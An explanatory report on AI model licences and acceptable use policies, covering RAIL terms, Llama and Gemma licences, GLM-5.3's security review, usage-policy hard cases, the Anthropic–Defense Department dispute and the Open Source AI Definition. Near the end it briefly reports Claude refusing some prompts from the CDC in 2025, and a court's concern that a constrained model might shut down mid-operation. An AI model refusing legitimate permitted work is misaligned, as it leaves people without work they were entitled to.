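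The technology lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found this clause weaker than it looks. It obliges a company to make the restrictions enforceable, but perhaps not to enforce them, and it leaves unclear who may. Mitchell imagined someone harassing him online with a company's modified version of a BigScience model. He could not tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to. He suggested that a stronger licence would oblige each company in the chain to enforce the terms and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and would let the people harmed enforce the restrictions themselves. This last change matters most for redress, because the victims of a scam are not parties to the licence.

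BigScience's licence has no clause ending it when a user breaks its terms. A user who sues over patents loses the patent licence, as under Apache 2.0, but the copyright licence is "irrevocable". The copyright grant is also "subject to" the other terms, so a developer could argue that it never permitted the forbidden uses. BigCode removed the word "irrevocable" and made compliance a condition of the grant, which puts the developer in a better position. The licence of ccBT (2025), a file-sharing project, goes furthest by letting the owner terminate it after any breach. The user must then delete the software and stop using it, though a user who has already broken the terms may not comply.

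The disclaimer resembles those in the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. The developer supplies the model "as is", promises nothing about its quality and accepts no liability to the user for damage. This protects the developer against claims from people who accepted the licence, but not from outsiders such as victims of fraud.

BigScience also tried to deal with faulty models through its licence, which reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and update the model electronically, and requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". The right has little practical value when a copy runs offline. The duty to update was the only term that required anyone to install a fix, and it could have helped in a case like GPT-4o's, where a developer needs people to replace a harmful version. Users disliked this duty. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience had critical failures in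 mind, but some users feared having to pay for every new version, even a worse one. Later licences, including BigCode's, dropped the duty.

| Term | MIT | Apache 2.0 | General OpenRAIL-M (2022) | OpenRAIL-M for code models | ccBT's plain RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying and sharing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Forbidden uses | None | None | 13 | 14 | 24 |
| Pass-on clause | None | None | Same restrictions | Same or equivalent restrictions | None, as sharing is forbidden |
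| Ending the licence | No clause | A patent lawsuit ends the patent licence | A patent lawsuit ends the patent licence | A patent lawsuit ends all rights | Owner may terminate after any breach |
| Duty to update | None | None | Reasonable efforts | None | None |

### One model in three hands

Suppose a university publishes a language model. A software company fine-tunes it for customer service and publishes the result, and a travel agent runs that version on its own servers as a booking assistant.

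| Who | MIT | Apache 2.0 | General OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Attach the licence | Attach the licence | Attach the licence and its list of forbidden uses |
| Software company | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Keep notices, supply the licence, mark changed files | Do all that Apache 2.0 requires, obey the restrictions, and write them into its own licence |
| Travel agent | Nothing, while the weights stay on its servers | Nothing, while the weights stay on its servers | Obey the restrictions and write them into its terms for customers |

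The licences differ most for the travel agent. The conditions in MIT and Apache 2.0 apply to copies, and the agent gives nobody a copy. The BigScience licence counts hosted access as distribution, so the agent has to bind its customers to the use restrictions even though they never receive the weights. Under BigCode's version, the software company would also have to keep the university's documentation and document its own changes to at least the same standard.

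The restrictions limit what companies between the original developer and the final user can offer. If the travel agent wanted the assistant to advise travellers about malaria tablets, the general licence's ban on medical advice would prevent it, and the software company could not lift the ban. The RAIL Initiative tells people in this position to ask the original developer for a separate licence. The software company could not publish its version under the MIT licence either, because that would let the next user do what the general licence forbids.

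Licence restrictions are harder to follow when models are combined. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, note that a product built from parts under different Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) will probably have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. If some parts are under the GPL, a copyleft software licence, it may not be possible to release the product under a RAIL.

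### Restrictions on business

A use restriction limits what someone may do with a model, while a commercial restriction depends on who the user is or how they make money. Many licences contain both, and people often discuss them together, but a commercial restriction usually does nothing to prevent harm. For example, a restriction that applies only to companies with millions of users would not affect a small group of fraudsters.

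Research-only terms are the simplest kind of use restriction. Meta offered the first LLaMA models under such terms. AI Pubs RAIL, a licence for academic authors, adds the same limit to a list of forbidden uses. Such a licence is a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL.

With Llama 2, Meta allowed commercial use but required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, which affected almost nobody but a handful of Meta's largest competitors. The licence also forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. McDuff and colleagues describe this as a ban on everything except making derivatives of Llama 2. That description is too broad, because businesses could use the model in ordinary products. An OpenRAIL allows people to train a rival on the model's output, but the rival must carry the use restrictions. Meta relaxed its ban in 2024 with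 Llama 3.1, whose licence allowed such training if the new model's name began with "Llama".

Google's original terms for its Gemma models were closer to a RAIL. They incorporated a separate policy of prohibited uses, required anyone who shared the model to impose the restrictions on recipients, and counted models trained on Gemma's output as derivatives. Google could also terminate the agreement after a breach and require the user to delete every copy. The terms set no limit on a user's size.

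The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, based its licence terms on the risk posed by each model or dataset. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, describes three licences, for low, medium and high risk. Lawyers, ethicists and scientists at Ai2 chose the risk level by scoring the likelihood and severity of harms such as discrimination, leaks of private information and fraud. All three licences restricted use. The medium-risk licence also limited distribution, and the high-risk licence limited both distribution and derivatives.

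In the licence, Ai2 also asked anyone who made a derivative to publish a report on its intended uses, data, funding and energy consumption before releasing it. The aim was to let outsiders scrutinise a derivative before it spread. Ai2 expected lawsuits to play only a supporting role in enforcement and reserved the right to name offenders on its website.

### The security review in GLM-5.3's licence

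The licence that Z.ai attached to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 uses a commercial threshold for a stated security purpose. The Italian company noze found in *GLM-5.3* that the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word, except for one added condition. Under that condition, a company above the threshold "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software" commercially (quoted in Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*).

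The condition applies if a company or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's total revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a business lets outsiders run or fine-tune models with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes products that use the model only for particular features, and services that only forward requests to someone else's computers. A large cloud company would need to pass the review, while a supermarket chain with the same revenue that used the model only in a shopping assistant would not.

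The scope and method of the review "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI", and the clause includes no standard, deadline or appeal. A rejected company could argue that Z.ai had acted unreasonably, but only after its competitors had started using the model. Brand and Lambert also note that the English text does not define "affiliates", although the corresponding Chinese term has a meaning in Chinese law. A hosting start-up with revenue of $50 million might or might not need the review, depending on whether a giant company with a 30% stake in it counts as an affiliate.

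Focusing on hosting companies is sensible because they can monitor what their customers do and close accounts. But a threshold this high leaves out smaller hosts, which may have weaker controls, and everyone who runs the model privately. The licence has no other use restrictions, even on hacking. Z.ai also sells hosted access to the model, so the review gives it some power over its largest potential competitors. The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* has no access gate, so nothing checks a company's size when it downloads the model.

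### How common use restrictions are

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face in May 2025. Only about 650,000 of them had a licence. Of those, 12.1% (roughly 79,000 models, or under 5% of all the pages) had a licence with use restrictions, and 61.5% had an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The million or so models without a licence are a separate problem, because their users have no express permission to do anything with them.

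McDuff and colleagues conclude in a 2024 paper that adoption of licences restricting how a model is used is increasing. Their figures show an increase in the number of models with such licences, but not in the share of models that have them.

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
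| May 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The share halved in 16 months while the number almost doubled. The comparison is approximate. The 2024 paper counted Llama 2's licence separately from RAILs, and if the later paper did the same, it somewhat understates how common use restrictions are. Even so, the decline in share is hard to reconcile with an early forecast, published by the software company Sonar, that RAIL might become the most important licence of the next three to five years.

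These figures are also weak evidence of what developers prefer. In the 2024 count, image generators were the most common type of model under a RAIL, because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to keep the restrictions, so thousands of hobbyists may have used a RAIL without choosing it.

The licence generator that the RAIL Initiative launched in March 2024 gives better evidence of what developers choose deliberately. A developer selects open, research-only or proprietary terms, then specifies whether the licence covers a model, source code or an application. The generator inserts 10 mandatory restrictions, including bans on warfare, undisclosed chatbots and predicting who will commit crimes, and offers 15 optional ones. By May 2025 people had made 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests. They chose research-only terms most often.

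| Optional restriction | Share of the 308 licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | 24% |
| Breaking any applicable law | 23% |
| Creating or spreading malware | 19% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including self-harm or controlled substances | 14% |
| Medical advice without human validation | 14% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including inciting violence | 13% |

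McDuff and colleagues suggest that people rarely chose the clauses on death and injury because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing either. A simpler explanation may be that the mandatory list already covers weapons and unaccredited medical advice. No optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of the licences, so most users seem to have been content with few additions. The makers of ccBT, however, chose 14 of the 15.

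Developers who write their own lists produce many versions of the same rule. BigScience, Meta and Google each forbade harassment in different words, so a company using models from all three needs a lawyer to compare the terms. One of four researchers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 paper said it was difficult for people to tell one licence from another. IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licences from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make such terms more consistent. A standard could save reading time and make licences easier to search, but its terms bind nobody until a developer puts them into a licence.

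### Why developers change licences

Stable Diffusion first moved towards openness. Its early research weights came with all rights reserved and a ban on redistribution. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* records the change to a RAIL, which let the public share and adapt the model while its makers kept some rules on use. McDuff and colleagues write that the model later switched to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL. But the open-source guide of the South Korean company SK Telecom lists RAILs for versions 1, 2 and XL, so the open-source period may have involved only the accompanying code or a minor release.

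The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model under a licence that forbade certain uses, then released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Brand and Lambert credit that decision with leading many other developers, especially Chinese ones, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year. A business choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one whose licence needs no legal advice. McDuff and colleagues add that developers are unsure what use restrictions will achieve while no court has tested them.

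Ai2 changed the licence of Dolma, its large collection of training text, to suit what it wanted to build. The conditions of the original ImpACT licence extended to derivatives, while the replacement, ODC-By, is a data licence that mainly requires attribution. According to McDuff and colleagues, the change enabled Ai2 to release OLMo, the family of language models it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. A restriction on one component can thus limit how anything made from it is licensed, even when the same organisation owns both.

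Adding restrictions to a model that people already use is harder than removing them. The RAIL Initiative warns that users may stay with the old version or develop it further themselves. Those who received a model under the MIT licence can normally keep using that copy on the same terms, so stricter terms on a new version work only if people want it enough to accept them. Z.ai could impose its review condition on GLM-5.3 because the model was much more capable than GLM-5.2, which remains available under the MIT licence.

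### Licence terms in late 2026

By September 2026 American developers were moving to more permissive licences, while several of the leading Chinese developers had added conditions to theirs. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta, whose terms had been the best-known alternatives to open-source licences, had both switched to Apache 2.0. The American company poolside also released its largest model, Laguna M.1, under Apache 2.0 and announced that open weights were "now our default", according to Interconnects.

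| Model | Licence | Added condition |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | Security review for hosting companies in groups with revenue above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Commercial agreement for companies that offer hosted use or fine-tuning |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Agreement above a revenue threshold, and a list of prohibited uses |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | MIT | None |
| Laguna M.1 | Apache 2.0 | None |

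Alibaba also attached a custom licence to its largest Qwen3.8 model. Not all Chinese developers do this for every model, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence. The reason for the difference is probably commercial. A model that can compete with the best hosted services is expensive to train, and a large cloud company could download it and sell access for less than the developer charges. Few companies would bother to do this with a weaker model, so its developer gains more from wide use.

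Most of the new conditions therefore restrict who may earn money from a model. Of the three custom licences in the table, only the MiniMax M3 licence lists prohibited uses. By switching to Apache 2.0, Google and Meta have given up the claim their old terms would have given them against someone who commits fraud with their models. The change does not automatically cover earlier models, so anyone who fine-tunes Llama 2 or an early Gemma model must still pass on the original restrictions unless the developer has relicensed that model.

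## Acceptable use policies and who interprets them

RAIL licences list forbidden uses in the licence itself, but many developers put the list in a separate acceptable use policy. The policy's effect depends on how they attach it to the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes these policies, which apply to users, from behaviour policies, which apply to the model. A developer that forbids users to build weapons may also train the model to refuse questions about weapons. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, but the written ban still applies to whoever agreed to it.

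### Three ways to attach a policy

OpenAI's terms of service require users of its hosted models to follow its usage policies. Its terms for teachers, for example, state that its policies "are hereby incorporated by reference into these Terms". A teacher who opens an account agrees to all of them, probably without reading them, and OpenAI can close the account if she breaks a rule. The provider can also usually change the rules for every customer at once. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time.

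A developer that publishes weights can incorporate its acceptable use policy into the licence. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi did this with its Falcon 180B language model, according to Klyman's post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. The policy then binds people who download the model without opening an account. If the licence reproduces the policy, each copy of the model normally keeps the version it came with. If the licence only links to a web page, the developer and the user may later disagree about which version applies.

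The weakest option is to publish a policy beside a permissive licence that does not mention it. OpenAI comes close to this with gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", as if users had to accept both. But the *Usage Policy* for the smaller model is two sentences long. The first describes OpenAI's aims, and the second reads "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, you agree to comply with all applicable law."

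The usage policy is worded as a contract, so it is slightly more than a request. It adds very little because users have to obey the law anyway and Apache 2.0 grants its rights without reference to the policy. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, the Hugging Face user Kenan023214 removed the policy file from a repository. Apache 2.0 protects certain notices, but these probably do not include a separate policy file.

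| Where the policy sits | Whom it binds | If the developer rewrites it | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Account holders | The new version applies to all of them | Close the account |
| Licence for the weights | Those who take the weights under the licence | Existing copies usually keep the old version | Claim a breach of the licence, if it finds out |
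| Beside a permissive licence | Probably nobody | Nobody's rights change | Ask the user to stop |

### What 30 developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman's study covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Twelve of the developers published the weights of their main model, and 19 were based in the United States. Klyman read each policy line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses.

| Prohibited use | Policies that named it |
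|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

Klyman suggests that some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability, because more of them explicitly banned disinformation than child abuse material. The counts are only weak evidence for this. All 30 policies banned illegal content, which includes child abuse material almost everywhere, so a developer could prohibit it without naming it. Disinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to ban it has to name it.

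The policies varied widely in length. Anthropic's prohibited 69 uses, OpenAI's 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute's only 6. Open-weight developers prohibited 24.5 uses on average and other developers 20, which is surprising because developers have little control over weights once they publish them. Klyman offers several explanations. Many open-weight developers copied the long standard list in a RAIL, and others had no policy and so were not in the sample. A developer that cannot enforce its policy against individuals also loses little by adding prohibitions.

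Some of the differences follow from where a developer is based or what it sells. Baidu and DeepSeek forbade content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, in words taken from Chinese regulatory guidance. Eleven Labs, which makes synthetic voices, forbade tricking people into revealing their passwords. Nine start-ups banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

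Klyman also calculated how often each pair of policies agreed across the 127 categories. The measure counts a use that neither policy names as agreement, so it makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute named 6 uses and the company Together named 7. Even with no uses in common, their policies would have agreed on 114 of the 127 categories, or 90%. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic, Amazon itself and other developers. Anthropic's much longer policy agreed with each of the others in fewer than 60% of categories. Amazon would therefore have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that companies in this position did so.

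Klyman cites a 2023 index that rated ten leading developers on transparency. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

### OpenAI's two policies in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, covers the company's hosted services. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake, but the policy doesn't commit the company to giving reasons. OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, sometimes under separate written terms. Klyman warned about such arrangements in 2024, because the public and regulators see only the published policy and may assume it applies to everyone.

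The most detailed rule bars customers from using OpenAI's models or their output to prepare training data, tasks or feedback for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. OpenAI says that training on its output can transfer abilities to a model without transferring the safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. In 2024, 22 of the 30 developers already banned either training on their models' output or building a competing service. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the rule as a clarification of existing restrictions. Customers who had read the old wording more narrowly may see it as a new restriction, but OpenAI applies its own reading when it decides whether they keep their accounts.

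OpenAI's rules for its hosted services don't apply to people who download gpt-oss. They may use the model to design conventional weapons, run an election campaign or train a rival model, all of which the hosted rules forbid, as long as they obey the law. OpenAI wrote both policies, so the difference probably reflects what the company can enforce and what users of open models will accept, rather than two views of what is harmful. Google's and Meta's switch to Apache 2.0 probably has a similar explanation.

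### Three hard cases

Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. OpenAI's hosted policy forbids tools that offer "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The clinic employs doctors, so whether the policy allows the chatbot depends on what counts as "appropriate" involvement. A doctor could approve every answer, check a sample each week, or approve the chatbot once before it opens to patients, and the policy does not specify which of these is enough. A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes medical actions. That suggests a doctor should see individual cases, but advice to buy an antihistamine may not be high-stakes.

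The wording has also changed. The October 2025 version, which the legal blog Practice Source quotes, prohibited giving such advice, so a patient who asked ChatGPT about her own rash was arguably involved in a breach. The new version covers only people who build or offer tools that advise others. The general BigScience licence bans medical advice outright, a rule that would be simpler to apply here and much harsher.

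Suppose a security researcher asks a hosted model for code that exploits a flaw in her employer's server, because she needs to prove that the flaw is real. OpenAI forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", but she has a good argument that the ban does not cover her, since her employer has agreed to the test. OpenAI cannot see who owns the server or what the owner has agreed to, so a filter has to work from the wording of the request. Hugging Face's staff were blocked in this way while investigating an attack on their own systems. If she instead downloads a model whose licence bans creating malware, no outside filter stops her, but she may well breach the licence because she does create an attack program.

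A satirist might make a video in which a politician gives an absurd speech. OpenAI bans deceit, impersonation and using people's likenesses without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The satirist's regular audience will understand the joke, but somebody who sees ten seconds of the video reposted without a caption may not, and the policy doesn't specify whose confusion matters. Other developers' rules differ. In Klyman's sample, AI21 Labs and Inflection banned all misinformation, which read literally includes an invented speech. The Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm, a rule that would allow most satire.

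### Who decides what the words mean

Reasonable people could disagree about all three cases, so the outcome depends on who applies the policy. On a hosted service, the provider applies it, first with automated filters and then with staff, and also hears any appeal. People who run downloaded weights decide for themselves whether they are complying, and their interpretation stands unless a dispute reaches court. If they instead use the model through a commercial host, the host will apply its own policy as well as the developer's.

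Vague terms tend to restrict legitimate users more than fraudsters, who are unlikely to consult a lawyer. Klyman expects companies to comply with the policies of open-weight models because of the legal risk, even where developers can do little to enforce them. A hospital's lawyers may therefore advise against a useful chatbot because they can't tell what "appropriate involvement" means.

Developers have good reasons for writing policies in general terms. They cannot foresee every misuse, and people can work around a precise list. A ban on "scams" covers a new kind of scam without an amendment. General rules work reasonably well when whoever applies them publishes their decisions, because users can then learn from earlier cases what the words mean. Courts publish their decisions, but few AI developers do. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell judgement from favouritism. For example,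 Hugging Face's co-founder removed the model of Xi Jinping singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

### Meta's exception for the US military

Military use shows most clearly how much an acceptable use policy depends on who interprets it, because developers have changed their rules for particular customers. OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Klyman links this change to the company's plans to partner with armed forces.

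Meta's policy for Llama also banned military use. In early November 2024, news reports revealed that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its policy did not allow this. A few days later, it announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama.

The ban had not stopped the Chinese researchers, who already had the weights. It had probably mattered more to American contractors, whose lawyers check licence terms. Meta could make the exception without changing the model, and it alone decided which governments would benefit.

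### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Since March 2025, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used versions of Anthropic's Claude built for national-security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the department more uses than it allowed commercial customers, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

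In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

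The department mainly argued that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

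Each side wanted a rule that it would interpret itself. The department had a reasonable point about the phone call, since few commanders would want to settle the meaning of "autonomous" with a supplier during an operation. But someone also has to interpret "all lawful uses". The government's own lawyers would decide, at least at first, which surveillance was lawful, and Amodei objected that the law itself had gaps.

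On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Two courts then reached different results.

| Court | Law | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
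| Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | A procurement law about sabotage by adversaries | For Anthropic | The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | For the department, 2–1 | The law's definition of risk is broader, and Anthropic's good intentions made no difference |

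The first court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier but objected to the wider penalties. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority in the second case took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model could shut down and make a military operation fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the lack of a remote switch did not settle the matter because the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use old versions indefinitely.

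Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

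If the ruling stands, a supplier's use policy can help justify excluding that supplier from defence work. OpenAI still publishes limits despite this risk. It requires approval for national-security uses, and under its November policy, approved customers must preserve human judgement over the use of force and follow its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to give way on the same two subjects. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much OpenAI's limits restrict the department, because that depends on the wording of contracts and on who interprets them.

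### A government with its own copy

A government can avoid such a dispute by running an open-weight model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights controls the model on its own terms, whatever the supplier's policy. This is true of models released under permissive terms. The only rule for gpt-oss is that users comply with applicable law, which is almost exactly what the department demanded from Anthropic, and any other government can download the model on the same terms. Grogan's claim was less true of Llama before November 2024, because a US defence contractor that wanted to respect the licence needed Meta's permission.

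If the government holds the weights, the model changes only when the government changes it, which also removes the appeals court's worry about new versions. The government can also remove unwanted refusals itself. By contrast, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, the agency had to work with Anthropic and its partners to resolve the problem.

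The government would have to give up some capability to use an open-weight model. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months, and according to the California court's order, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Defense Department might regard that as a worse supply-chain risk than a clause in Anthropic's contract.

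## Whether a model with use restrictions is open source

A government that wants a model free of its supplier's rules can't rely on the label "open source". Meta called Llama open source even though its licence forbade a list of uses, including military ones. The organisations that defined free and open-source software reject this use of the term. The dispute has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from duties that apply to other models.

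### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

The programmer Richard Stallman started the GNU Project in 1983 to write an operating system that its users could control. The GNU Project calls software free, whatever its price, if its users may run it, study and change its source code, redistribute exact copies, and distribute modified versions. The project's *What is Free Software?* defines the first of these freedoms, freedom 0, as the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose".

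The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains a similar standard for open-source licences. Under its sixth rule, a licence must not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* also allows a licence to warn users about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but not to incorporate those controls. Presumably, someone who breaks export law then faces legal penalties but keeps the licence. OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss-20b, under which users "agree" to comply with all applicable law, would probably break this rule if it were part of the licence. However, the policy only accompanies the model's licence, Apache 2.0, which remains open source.

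### The Open Source AI Definition

Software licences assume that whoever has the source code can change the program. A model's weights are harder to work with, because no programmer wrote them. In October 2024 OSI therefore published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative requires the same four freedoms, including use for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", and also requires the developer to supply what people need to modify the system:

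- the weights and other parameters, under terms that OSI approves
- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the model, under an open-source licence
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The data requirement caused the most argument. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that developers don't have to make the training data available, which fits the text of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter about data that can legally be shared.

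| Training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, patient records | A detailed description of its contents and how the developer collected it |

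OSI argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code. Volunteers who helped write its definition of open-source AI concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more to someone modifying a model. Privacy and copyright law may also let a developer train on data it cannot share. OSI wanted open-source AI to be possible in medicine, where a hospital could follow a developer's description of the training data and build a similar dataset from its own patients. However, a skilled person without access to patient data could not build an equivalent model.

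The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman also founded, judges the same example differently. According to slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), the FSF would call an application trained on private medical data nonfree as a whole, although using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another free-software organisation, did not know whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training data, and expected that finding a good answer would take at least a decade.

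Other critics think the definition requires too much. The slides mention that people have made thousands of Llama derivatives without Meta's training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition. The derivatives show that people can usefully modify a model with only its weights. But people can't use the weights alone to check what data a model was trained on, or to retrain it without a disputed source.

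Volunteers tried the definition on existing models before OSI published it. In their results, restrictive terms and missing materials are separate issues.

| Model | Do the terms allow any use? | Did the developer publish enough to modify it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Pythia | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| BLOOM, StarCoder2 | No | Apparently | Would probably pass under different terms |
| Mixtral, Phi-2 | Yes | No | Failed |
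| Llama 2 | No | No | Failed |

OSI says these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual models. In a 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues name Google's T5 as a model that would not qualify, but OSI lists it among those that passed.

BLOOM is the most useful case because its use restrictions seem to be the main reason it does not qualify as open source. Its developers disclosed much more about BLOOM than Mistral did about Mixtral, which many people call open source because of its Apache 2.0 licence.

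### The argument between the open-source and RAIL camps

Stallman made the best-known case against use restrictions in an essay about software in general. In an April 2026 post, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager applied similar reasoning to RAILs and called them nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post at length. The post also complains that a RAIL doesn't require developers to release their training data or code, but neither do MIT and Apache 2.0, so this is no reason to prefer those licences.

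The critics' first concern is that use restrictions would leave users unsure what they may do with their software. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman imagines an operating system that includes programs whose licences forbid using them to process meat, or any vegetable except spinach. Before each task, users would have to check the licences of the programs they had chosen and of the hundreds of components those programs rely on. He expects most people would give up and use proprietary software.

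Supporters of RAILs answer that standard clauses reduce this work. McDuff and colleagues found that most licences draw on a list of about 25 clauses, sometimes in almost identical words. Mitchell saw a precedent in the GNU General Public License (GPL), which began as separate licences for individual programs before GNU produced a reusable version. But the evidence that clauses are converging is fairly weak. When McDuff and colleagues compared pairs of consecutive words, most licences had an overlap of at least 10% with at least one other, which still leaves a lawyer plenty to compare. Standard wording also doesn't settle what a vague clause means. However, a company that uses two or three models has far fewer licences to read than Stallman's user with hundreds of components.

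The critics also argue that use restrictions burden honest users while wrongdoers ignore them. Stallman gives the example of a licence that bans torture. Developers enforce licences through the state's courts, so a state that tortures people has little to fear from such a licence. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are ineffective. Mitchell asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

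The RAIL licences were meant to establish norms within the AI community, a broader aim than stopping determined criminals. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarises a panel that included McDuff and Contractor, where speakers traced the licences to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. Norms can influence careless but law-abiding companies, which also cause harm.

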